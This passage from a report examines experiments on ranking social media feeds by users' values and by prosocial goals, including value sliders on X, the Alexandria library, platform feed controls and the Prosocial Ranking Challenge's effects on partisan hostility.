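Average error is a fairly easy test for rare values, because most posts don't express them. The human ratings come from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), where the average rating for power was about 0.4. A program that always answered 0 would have an average error of about 0.4 on power, which is better than GPT-4o's 0.60, but it could never find a post about power. The few high ratings determine which posts reach the top of a feed.

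### Readers who see different values

Epstein and colleagues collected the ratings to find out how much people agree about the values in a post. They had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each, after training them and testing whether they understood the task. For each post, they compared how two people ranked the 19 values, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o.

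These results look worse than the error figures, although both checks use the same collection of ratings. One reason is that correlation can be low despite broad agreement when most ratings are 0. If two people each see a single, different value in a post, their correlation is slightly below zero, even though they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent. The measure also leaves out posts in which either person sees no values, even when both agree that there are none. Neither check directly measures whether the model would put a set of posts in the same order as the user on a given value, which is what matters for ranking a feed.

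Some of the disagreement is still substantial. One post described a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher after a professional team drafted him. One rater saw a story about gratitude, which fits caring and responsibility, while another saw a story about his success. The post goes to the bottom of Jeff's feed if the model labels it the first way and near the top if it labels it the second way. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in posts.

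Epstein and colleagues trained the model further on the 600 posts that people agreed about most, which raised its average correlation with individual raters to 0.294. They then adjusted its ratings to each person, using their answers to 25 questions about the values in sample posts. This raised the correlation to 0.334, higher than people's agreement with each other. Disagreement among readers is therefore a reason to personalize the ratings as well as the weights. The slider experiments used the ordinary model, so some people probably got feeds that matched someone else's reading of their values.

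### Picking out a feed ranked by one value

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran their first experiment in March 2025 with 141 US adults. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed on X, and a 57-item questionnaire measured how much the person cared about each of Schwartz's values.

Participants then saw two unlabeled feeds side by side, each with 20 posts from the same pool of about 270. One showed the posts in X's order, and the other ranked them by a single value the participant held strongly. The researchers named and defined the value and asked which feed contained more of it. Each person did this for four different values.

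Participants chose the value-ranked feed in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Fifty-two people chose correctly in all four trials, compared with about nine expected from guessing. The results varied a lot by value.

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | 16 | 94% |
| Caring | 39 | 90% |
| Equality | 55 | 89% |
| Achievement | 30 | 87% |
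| Independent thought | 84 | 73% |
| Pleasure | 39 | 69% |
| Novelty | 18 | 67% |
| Independent action | 71 | 62% |
| Respect | 17 | 47% |

Some values may be harder to understand. The researchers also suggest that X's feed already favors openness to change, so ranking by novelty, for instance, changes it less. Their analysis of participants' feeds supports this for pleasure and novelty, which were the most prominent values in X's own ranking. This explanation doesn't explain the result for respect. With only 17 trials, the true rate for respect could be anywhere from about 24 to 71 percent.

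### Setting several sliders at once

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw all 19 sliders, but the researchers randomly set how many each person could move, from one to five, or all 19. Participants watched their feed change as they adjusted the sliders, then had to tell their own ranking from X's in four new sets of posts.

People were right 72.6 percent of the time when they moved a single slider and 61.5 percent of the time when they moved more than one. After this initial drop, moving more sliders made no significant difference. The researchers had not planned in advance to compare one slider with several, but an earlier pilot had shown a similar pattern.

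People would reach a success rate of 61.5 percent by knowing the answer in only 23 percent of trials and guessing in the rest. When a feed combines several values, a post can rank high because of any of them, so the effect of each is harder to see. The feed may still follow the weights exactly, but a user who can't see the effect of a setting will have trouble correcting it.

An interface could still offer more than one slider. Participants didn't find several sliders significantly more work than one, and some who could move only a few complained about having to choose. Others found 19 too many. A platform could start with the four groups and let people open each one to adjust the individual values, though the study didn't test this.

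### What the sliders stood for

The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders generally chose weights that moderately matched their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. They had a weaker tendency to give opposing values opposite weights, with a correlation of magnitude 0.15.

Separate sessions in which 13 people talked through their choices help explain these modest figures. One participant turned up the achievement slider to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned that slider down because discussions of nature on Twitter bring out the worst in people. What people value in life can therefore differ from what they want in their feeds. A platform that set the sliders from a personality questionnaire would have shown the second participant more of the discussions they wanted to avoid.

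The order of posts in the feeds that people built was almost unrelated to X's order. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of posts in two rankings. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order, −1 if all are reversed, and 0 if half are. The average across 188 feeds was 0.06, so about 53 percent of pairs were in the same order.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero tau shows that the sliders change the feed a great deal, but it can't establish this conclusion alone, because a randomly shuffled feed would also have a tau near zero. The direction of the change is better evidence, since feeds shifted toward posts about the welfare of others and, to a lesser extent, openness to change. Posts about achievement, power, wealth and reputation gained much less.

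X had also already chosen the posts to be ranked. If none were about humility, a user who turned humility all the way up would still see none. A platform that applied the user's weights when selecting candidate posts could serve that user much better.

### Seventy-eight values instead of nineteen

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, chose the values for *Alexandria* differently. They combined six existing lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, the list by Schwartz's predecessor Milton Rokeach, and the list by Stray and colleagues that HERMES used. They started with 145 values and kept 111 that a model could identify in a single post. They then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78.

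Their browser extension works much like the sliders. It collects about 70 posts from X, has a smaller model rate each from 0 to 2 on the values the user has chosen, and reorders them in five to ten seconds. Users can search the library and get suggestions based on their earlier choices.

In an experiment with 257 people, some had the full library and others had only one of the six lists. Equality had an average weight of 0.50 among people whose single list included it, but only 0.07 among people with the full library. The researchers suggest that people with more choice replaced equality with more specific values such as tolerance or compassion. Someone who saw only the single-list results might have concluded that users felt strongly about equality in particular.

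This supports the complaint that a list of values influences what people say they value, and it is a reason to prefer a long list. But a long list has gaps too. Participants given a single list named values they felt were missing from it, and the full library covered 55 of the 84 answers that expressed a value. The values it didn't cover included queerness and building great wealth.

Twelve people tried both versions in interviews, and ten preferred the full library. Kolluri and colleagues did not test whether people could recognize the feeds they had made, so it is unclear whether the extra precision carries over to the ranking. People already had trouble seeing the effect of more than one of Schwartz's 19 values. Alexandria also has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle, so it can't show users which of the 78 values are likely to conflict.

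Rating posts one at a time excludes some values. Kolluri and colleagues had to drop diversity of content because no single post is diverse. Fixed weights on single items also can't express a wish for a balance of left-wing and right-wing sources, just as they can't express the Pittsburgh participants' goals for the overall distribution of food. A platform could rerank the whole list to achieve that balance, but users would need a way to control the reranking.

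### What platforms let users change

Commercial platforms have also begun to give users more control, mainly over topics. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, a feature that shows people the topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them ask for more or less of a topic. The feature started with short videos in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that recommendations adapted surprisingly quickly in a test, but that users could not ask for fewer ads.

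On Threads, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request affects the feed for three days. Threads also lets people create separate feeds for topics or people they choose, as Meta's *User Control* explains. Bluesky goes further by letting users subscribe to feed algorithms that other people made, or create their own with tools such as SkyFeed and Graze.

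| Control | What the user can change | What the user can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Value sliders (experiment on X) | Weights on 19 values | Which posts X selects |
| Alexandria (extension for X) | Weights on 78 values | Which posts X selects, and the feed in the mobile app |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | More or less of a topic | The number of ads |
| Threads' Dear Algo | More or less of something, for three days | How the ranking weighs the request |
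| Threads' custom feeds | Topics and people in a separate feed | The main feed |
| Bluesky's custom feeds | Which algorithm to use, or how their own works | The weights in a feed that someone else made |

Topics are easier to understand than Schwartz's values, and the think-aloud sessions suggest that many people start with a topic in mind. But a topic control can't separate a calm explanation of a tax bill from an insulting quarrel about it. Someone who wants to follow politics without the quarrels needs a control for tone as well as topic.

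Another disadvantage of Dear Algo is that requests are public. Public requests are fine for someone who wants more basketball during a game, but less suitable for someone who wants fewer posts about dieting because of an eating disorder. Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds.

A Dear Algo request can affect the feed for longer than three days. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that if users engage with many of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. What the feed shows after the request expires would therefore depend on how users behaved while it was active.

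### What people want and what they click on

People often click on things they say they don't want. Letting those clicks override their requests makes sense if the clicks show what they really want. Researchers call what people say they want their stated preferences, and what their behavior suggests they want their revealed preferences.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted in a feed with what they engaged with. Participants spent a minute with an imitation feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with these sources any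 more than with low-quality ones.

The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with a type of low-quality post after giving it one coin or none, so we can learn little from the interviews about how common this gap between coins and engagement is. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, so even someone who liked all the posts almost equally would give most of them one coin or none. A single click on a conspiracy story could then count as a gap.

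The 20 interviewees next designed a feed for an imaginary young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, by choosing and ordering posts from a set of 15. They talked mainly about balance and accuracy, but also made room for entertainment. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by total engagement did, and overlapped with that feed less than random selections did.

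Four people built something closer to an engagement feed. Two did so deliberately because they imagined themselves as the company. The other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know which sources to trust. An accuracy slider would have helped those two more than picking posts themselves, provided someone else had rated the sources well.

The study shows that people can describe and build a feed that differs from one ranked by engagement. It is weaker evidence of what they would want for themselves, since they were choosing for imaginary people. The researchers chose this setup to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers, but participants could still easily put a long science article at the top because they would never have to read the feed.

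Kim and colleagues regard considered answers as closer to people's real preferences than quick reactions. That seems right in many cases, such as when a person wants to stop reading angry posts at midnight but keeps opening them. It is less clear when someone says they want serious news but happily watches cooking videos every evening. A platform could distinguish these cases by asking people afterward whether they were glad they had seen a post, since neither sliders nor clicks provide this information.

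### People who never touch the sliders

Social Media Today predicted that few people would use Instagram's topic controls, because most just want to open the app and scroll. It gave no usage figures, but the prediction is plausible. Some of Kim's interviewees also expected that many people would not care, and one pointed out that existing controls are often hidden in the settings.

The experiments can't resolve this objection, because the researchers paid participants to use the controls. Participants with the full Alexandria library weighted about half of its 78 values in roughly ten minutes. Few people are likely to do that in everyday use.

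A control that only 2 percent of users touch could still help people like those with anxiety or depression in Milton's workshops, who badly wanted such tools. But controls alone would do nothing for everyone else. In the slider system, leaving every weight at zero gives every post a score of zero, so all posts tie and the feed stays as X ranked it. A company that offers sliders therefore still has to justify its default ranking.

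Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two less demanding ways to find out what people value. Users could have a button for marking that a post "aligns with my values", or they could describe what they want in their own words. A written description could express conditions that sliders can't, such as wanting posts about societal security and caring, but only when the subject is politics. The system would have to interpret the description correctly, and the user would have to be able to tell whether it had.

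### A recognizable feed and a better one

Neither slider experiment asked people which of the two feeds they would rather read. People's ability to recognize a feed shows that the settings have a visible effect, which any useful control needs. But people could easily recognize a feed that contains far too much of what they asked for.

A more basic difficulty than the missing questions is that a post can express a value without serving it. One of the researchers' example posts reports that a child carrying a white flag has been killed in a war. They gave it 6 for caring and 5 for equality, so with Jeanne's weights it would score 11 points and appear near the top of her feed. She might want to see it, because caring about people includes knowing what happens to them. But after an hour of similar posts she might be too upset to help anyone. A feed that served her wish to care for people might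 instead show her that a friend was ill.

The interviews about Alexandria come a little closer to measuring benefit. Participants liked having control, and some said that it made them more aware of the values in their feeds. But they tried the new tool in single sessions of 30 to 45 minutes with a researcher present. To find out whether value ranking benefits users, researchers would have to let people use it for months, then compare their satisfaction and well-being with those of people who kept the ordinary feed. They could also count how many people switched back to the ordinary feed. Kolluri and colleagues call for a long-term study of this kind.

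### Effects on everyone else

Even a feed that satisfies its user affects other people. If many users give tradition less weight, people who post about their religion lose readers, although they had no part in the decision. The formula has no term for the people who post, so it can't give a little-known author the extra exposure that X's own rules sometimes provide.

Users may also shut out views they dislike. Because values are related to political views, ranking by values could separate liberals from conservatives even if nobody asked for that. In Kim's study, participants' feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed. This is some reassurance, but the researchers had chosen a balanced set of 15 posts, and the participants were thinking about what would be good for somebody else.

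Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can raise or lower any value in their feeds, based on how often it appears in other people's. For example, if tolerance appeared in at least 2 percent of posts in almost everyone's feed, no user could reduce it below that. They also mention algorithms that find posts with opposing values but broad appeal. Either measure would reduce the control that the sliders give users, and someone would have to decide by how much. The researchers leave open how platforms, communities and users should divide that power.

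A platform or government could also set the weights and use the ratings to promote posts that value obedience in everyone's feed. Epstein and colleagues warn that advertisers and campaigns could use value ratings to tailor their persuasion. A user's slider settings would be especially useful for this because they are a voluntary profile of what the person cares about. A browser extension that kept the weights on the user's device would reduce the risk, but the platform could not then use them to select posts.

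Letting users adjust their own feeds is also unlikely to prevent some harms. A person who enjoys insults aimed at the other party has little reason to choose to see fewer of them, even if they make politics worse for everybody. A feed meant to reduce partisan hostility would therefore have to change what such people see without waiting for them to ask.

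## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: feeds designed to reduce partisan hostility

Several groups of researchers have built feeds that pursue a societal goal whether or not users ask for it. Their main goal has been to reduce affective polarization, the tendency of people who support one political party to dislike those who support the other. This is different from disagreement about policy, since two people can want different taxes and still be happy to be neighbors. Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

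The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five such feeds around the 2024 US presidential election. It built on two earlier projects, which had worked out how to score posts for a societal value and how to rerank a platform's feed without the platform's help.

### Turning a survey scale into a ranking rule

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turn a measure that social scientists have already tested into instructions for rating posts, then have a language model apply the instructions to every post. They call the result a societal objective function.

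Their measure came from a study of 32,059 people and covers eight attitudes: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, distrust of people in general, reluctance to have contact with the other side, and biased judgment of politicized facts. The original survey asked about people's own attitudes, so Jia and colleagues had to define what it means for a post to promote one. They gave each post 1 to 3 points per attitude, for a total between 8 and 24. On dislike of the other party, a post got 3 points if it contained both partisan name-calling and emotional or exaggerated language, 2 if it contained only one of these, and 1 if it contained neither.

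*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, includes the instructions for scoring posts on partisan violence. A post gets 3 points if it supports violence and contains name-calling and emotion, but 2 for name-calling or emotion alone. An insult therefore raises a post's violence score even if nothing in the post is violent, and the total score counts the same angry tone at least twice.

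In March 2023, Jia and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,380 Democrats and Republicans using a mock feed of 60 political posts from Facebook. Putting the high-scoring posts at the bottom of the feed reduced dislike of the other party by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with ranking by engagement. A chronological feed reduced it by a similar amount, so the experiment is better evidence against ranking by engagement than for this particular score. It found no significant effect on support for undemocratic practices.

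The researchers had rated those posts by hand. GPT-4's total scores correlated with theirs at 0.75, and a second experiment using GPT-4's ratings, with 558 people, found about the same effect. In the first experiment, the researchers also tried covering high-scoring posts with content warnings. People saw the warnings as more of a threat to free speech than the other feeds, and conservatives who got the warnings became more hostile than conservatives who got the engagement feed.

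### Ten days on X

People in the mock-feed experiments read only political posts, for an average of five to seven minutes, and answered questions immediately afterward. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the idea on people's own X feeds in the summer before the 2024 election. They used a simpler score, in which a language model counted how many of the eight attitudes a political post expressed, and they classed posts with four or more as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

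The 1,256 people who completed the study used X with their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the researchers changed some participants' feeds. In one experiment, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched the viewer's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

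People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Either result alone would be weak evidence, but chance is a less likely explanation for both because they came from separate groups and went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The two effects were similar in size, even though demotion cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent and the additions raised it by only 23 percent.

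People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when their feeds contained fewer hostile posts, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly. Piccardi and colleagues measured the political effect one day after the experiment, so they could not tell how long it lasted. They enrolled only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

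### Reranking without the platform

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide by the same team, explains how outsiders can run such experiments with a browser extension, a small program added to a web browser. When someone opens X, the platform sends a batch of posts to the browser. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends it to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order. The page looks the same to the user. In the ten-day experiment, the process took about three seconds when the feed first opened, and 74 percent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

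As in the slider experiments, the extension receives only the posts that the platform has already selected. Researchers can easily move a post down, but to add one they must find it elsewhere, for example by monitoring a list of accounts. The method also doesn't work in phone apps, and it changes what participants read without changing what their friends read or what politicians write.

### An open contest with expert judges

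In January 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, invited anyone to propose an algorithm for a larger experiment. In its call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the center offered $60,000 in prizes and promised to test up to five winners on real users. Jonathan Stray, who had earlier led the work on the list of values that HERMES used, ran the project with six other researchers.

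Judges were to consider scientific merit, technical quality and "desirability", which meant that an entrant's proposed change "seems like a good idea", though the call did not specify to whom. All 11 judges named in the call were academics at American universities. The organizers were to choose the outcomes to measure, starting from a set in an earlier study, but they invited suggestions.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries, and the judges picked eight finalists. One finalist proposed a warning against scrolling further once the feed had run out of good content. Others proposed demoting moral outrage or links to unreliable news. The experiment included three finalists' algorithms and two others that the organizers chose. Those two used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also paid part of their cost.

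The field is small, and Magdalena Wojcieszak was both a judge and a member of a winning team. The organizers removed names from the entries and said that judges would not assess entries for which they had a conflict of interest.

### Five ways to build a bridge

Most of the algorithms relied on bridging. *Bridging-based ranking* favors content that appeals to groups who usually disagree, or that helps them understand each other. Showing people more posts from the other party isn't necessarily bridging, because an insulting post would increase hostility.

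Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe the five algorithms:

- **Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments by how much reasoning, personal experience, shared interest, compassion, respect and curiosity they contained, as rated by Jigsaw's classifiers.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same ratings but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
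- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used posts in which a source the user usually agreed with took a position the user did not share, or the reverse.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
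- **Add News** inserted stories on topics the user already read about, from 95 outlets that two rating services considered reliable. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. They made up at most 15 percent of the feed.

The two Jigsaw algorithms differ only in their formula. The one that also demotes toxic posts calculates

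score = B − ½D − ½T

where B is the average of the six bridging ratings, D is the average for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and T is the average for toxicity, including insults and threats. Uprank Bridging uses B alone. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Post | B | D | T | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse's angry account of a ward closing | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
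| A polite thank-you to a volunteer | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Uprank Bridging puts this post first because the nurse explains what happened and why it matters. Her anger lowers the post's score by 0.17 points for divisive rhetoric and 0.10 for toxicity, enough to rank it below the thank-you note in the other feed.

Diverse Approval used a language model to predict how an average Democrat and an average Republican would each rate a post from 1 to 5, rather than rating its tone directly. The system used the lower of the two scores, so a post could not succeed by appealing to only one side. A post with scores of 5 and 2 was ineligible, while one with 3 and 3 could appear, even though the first pair has a higher average. No actual Democrats or Republicans rated the posts, and the team did not systematically check whether the model's predictions matched real people's opinions.

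### Who stayed until the end

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, X and Reddit. Market research firms invited people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. About 255,000 started the screening questions, and 17,095 installed the extension. The researchers analyzed 9,386 who answered at least one survey and kept the extension for at least a week. They assigned two-sevenths of participants to a control group and one-seventh to each algorithm.

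Everyone had an unchanged feed for at least the first two weeks. The thousands who quit in the first week therefore left before any algorithm had changed their feeds, so their departure doesn't bias the comparison between groups. The later losses are more worrying. The last survey, in January 2025, drew only 3,739 responses, about two-fifths of the sample. Treated and control participants completed the later surveys at almost the same rate, which is reassuring about the comparison, but those who remained may still be atypical. Participants already leaned Democratic (62 percent), and people willing to keep a researcher's software in their browser for months may be unusually patient with changes to their feeds.

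"Six months" also slightly overstates how long participants had used the altered feeds by the last survey. The three contest winners started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on October 21, about three months before that survey.

### A small fall in polarization

The researchers had announced beforehand that their main analysis would compare all five algorithms, pooled, with the control group. Their index of polarization combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The index fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. In the table, bold figures are significant at the 5 percent level. "Experience" is an index of what people reported about their time on the platforms, and lower figures are worse.

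| Algorithm | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
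| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues describe the change as reversing about two and a half years of polarization. The thermometer result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, but the combined index is significant.

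Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees in the ten-day experiment on X, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 degrees is a rise in warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 degrees is a reduction in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which can also shrink because people grow cooler toward their own. About half of the Challenge's effect seems to have come from this cooling, and neither the cooling nor the warming toward the other party is statistically significant by itself. Some people would welcome slightly weaker party loyalty, but that is different from getting opponents to like each other.

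Pooling made it possible to detect such a small effect. The organizers had planned for about 1,500 people per algorithm, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and every estimate is less than half that. However, a platform can't use the pooled result to choose which algorithm to adopt. Two algorithms had significant effects on their own, but the data don't show that they differ from the other three. All five estimates point in the same direction, which gives some support to the idea that many kinds of constructive content help.

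The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, and the polarization result has one of about 0.02. That standard is probably too strict here, since four of the algorithms were designed specifically to reduce polarization, but the result is still much less certain than one would expect from the number of participants. The effect also shrinks to 0.015 and loses significance when the people who used X before the changes began are excluded, although it stays the same when only the heavier X users are excluded.

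Trust in people in general rose slightly. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The result for knowledge is surprising because Add News was designed to improve it. However, the test was crude because participants marked only five headlines as true or false in each survey.

### Time on the platforms

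Participants used the platforms on their computers for only a few minutes a day, so the small pooled changes in time amount to roughly 7 percent less on Facebook, 11 percent less on Reddit and 11 percent more on X. The extension couldn't record phone use, so participants may have shifted some of this time to or from their phones.

The pooled figures for time appear to describe mainly the two Jigsaw algorithms. They match the combined figures for those two to within a thousandth of a minute, while a simple average of all five algorithms would give an increase on X of about 0.13 minutes instead of 0.32. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who started on the same dates, and the control group started on the same date as the two earliest algorithms. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute, even though the pooled figure is an increase.

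Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier feeds don't have to conflict with a platform's business. The results for X support this better than those for Facebook, where a loss of 7 percent would be hard for a company to accept. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Facebook once canceled a plan to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world" because demoting them reduced how much people used the site.

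Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, measured by an index of whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. In standard deviations, this decline was larger than the fall in polarization. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes had the worst results, and both filled part of the feed with posts from accounts the user had not chosen to follow. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, or that the algorithms did worse because nobody had tested them on users and refined them first.

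### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

Researchers working with Meta had tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election: chronological feeds, no reshared posts, less content from like-minded sources, and no political ads. None of these changes affected polarization. In 2026, another group reported that switching X users between the ranked and chronological feeds did not affect polarization either.

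The organizers of the Challenge attribute the difference to what the algorithms selected. Meta's experiments changed the date order or source of posts, and a chronological feed can contain just as many insults as a ranked one. This explanation is plausible, and the ten-day experiment on X, which changed hostile content directly, supports it. But the results may conflict less than they seem. A change of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny, and some of Meta's changes could have had undetected effects of that size.

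The organizers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. It would then work on phones, people who felt less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. These effects are possible, but a browser extension can't test them. Writers could also learn to game the ranking by adding a personal story and a respectful phrase to the same attack. Bernstein and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent in which misinformation spread further when Facebook began to favor conversation between friends.

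### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

Three members of the Challenge's core team also tested a simpler intervention. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For some of them, an extension hid every post and comment with a toxicity score above 0.33, meaning that a classifier predicted more than a third of human raters would call it toxic.

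The intervention made users feel worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. A group that had a similar number of randomly chosen posts removed showed no such effect, so seeing fewer posts can't alone explain it.

The researchers think the filter cut people off from others. A friend's angry post about an election may be unpleasant, but users can also learn from it what the friend is going through. Loneliness increased by 0.34 standard deviations. Symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities or organizations, and they hardly changed among people who mainly used Reddit, which is organized around topics. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognizable affiliation came from the user's own side.

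The Challenge found no such harm. Among people whose feeds demoted toxic posts, well-being hardly changed, and the estimate is precise enough to make a decline of 0.15 standard deviations unlikely. The two studies used different questionnaires and different interventions, since people can still see a demoted post if they keep scrolling. The filtering study had only 664 participants, so it needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating, because online hate can lead to violence against minorities. They suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to read them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers.

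### Who chose the goal

In the experiments with value sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users decide what to see more of. In the Challenge, researchers proposed the algorithms, other researchers judged whether the changes were desirable, and the organizers chose the outcomes. Participants decided only whether to take part. In the screening question, the team told them it was "trying to make a better user experience" and would make small changes to their feeds, but did not mention political hostility. Leaving out the goal was reasonable for an experiment, because knowing it might have changed people's answers, but it also means that participants' consent does not show that they supported the goal.

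There is a serious case for letting experts choose such goals. A person gains little from seeing fewer insults, but everybody benefits from a calmer political climate, so people may not use a control that changes only their own feed even if they would like everyone's feed to change. Declining to choose a societal goal also doesn't make a platform neutral. Bernstein and colleagues argue that ranking by engagement already promotes certain values, mostly individual enjoyment and stimulation, without stating them. An explicit score is at least open to criticism, such as the point about counting angry language twice.

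The goal also has broad support. Jia and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 80 percent of people in each party were concerned about the country's growing divisions. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans, so their algorithm does not seem to have favored either party.

But people who agree that division is bad may still disagree about what to do about it. Jia and colleagues, who call their approach "top-down", concede that anger may be the right response to injustice and that protest is an essential part of politics. Suppose a candidate refuses to accept an election defeat, and an opponent writes a furious post about it. A score that penalizes name-calling and emotion could demote the opponent's criticism more than the candidate's calmly worded refusal. Applying the same rule to both parties' language is fair only if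 tone is what matters, and experts have no special authority to make that political judgment.

The experts could also be wrong about the measure. Many of them care about polarization because they think it weakens democracy, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence that disliking the other party is linked to supporting violence or undemocratic conduct. The results of the Challenge and of Jia and colleagues' mock feed study fit this doubt. Both changed participants' feelings toward parties, but the Challenge found no significant change in support for partisan violence, and the mock feed study found none in support for undemocratic practices.

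Secrecy is the most troubling part of moving from an experiment to a permanent feed. Jia told Northeastern University that users of the reranked X feed could not notice the change, and that the team had removed nothing because of possible concerns about censorship. Demotion is milder than removal, but few users scroll far enough to find a demoted post, and its author cannot know why it reached so few people. A government could demote criticism of its leaders just as quietly. Good intentions at Berkeley cannot prevent this, but public rules about the goal, the score and who may change them would offer some protection.

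Experts are best placed to say whether an algorithm reduces hostility and what else it does, but the people whose feeds would change should decide whether the benefit is worth the drawbacks. The Challenge has made that question concrete enough to ask, although nobody asked its participants. A representative group of users could consider whether they would accept a slightly worse experience in exchange for a very small fall in hostility, and whether demoting the nurse's post is acceptable.

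Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create prosocial feeds. Users would know what their feed was for and could leave it. But like the value sliders, these feeds would probably not reach people who enjoy attacks on the other party.

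## Who decided what in the seven cases

Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had less say than those in any of the other six cases. The table compares all seven, and its last column uses the four levels that Ekstrand and colleagues set out: consultation, involvement, participation and co-production. "None" means nobody asked the group about the design.

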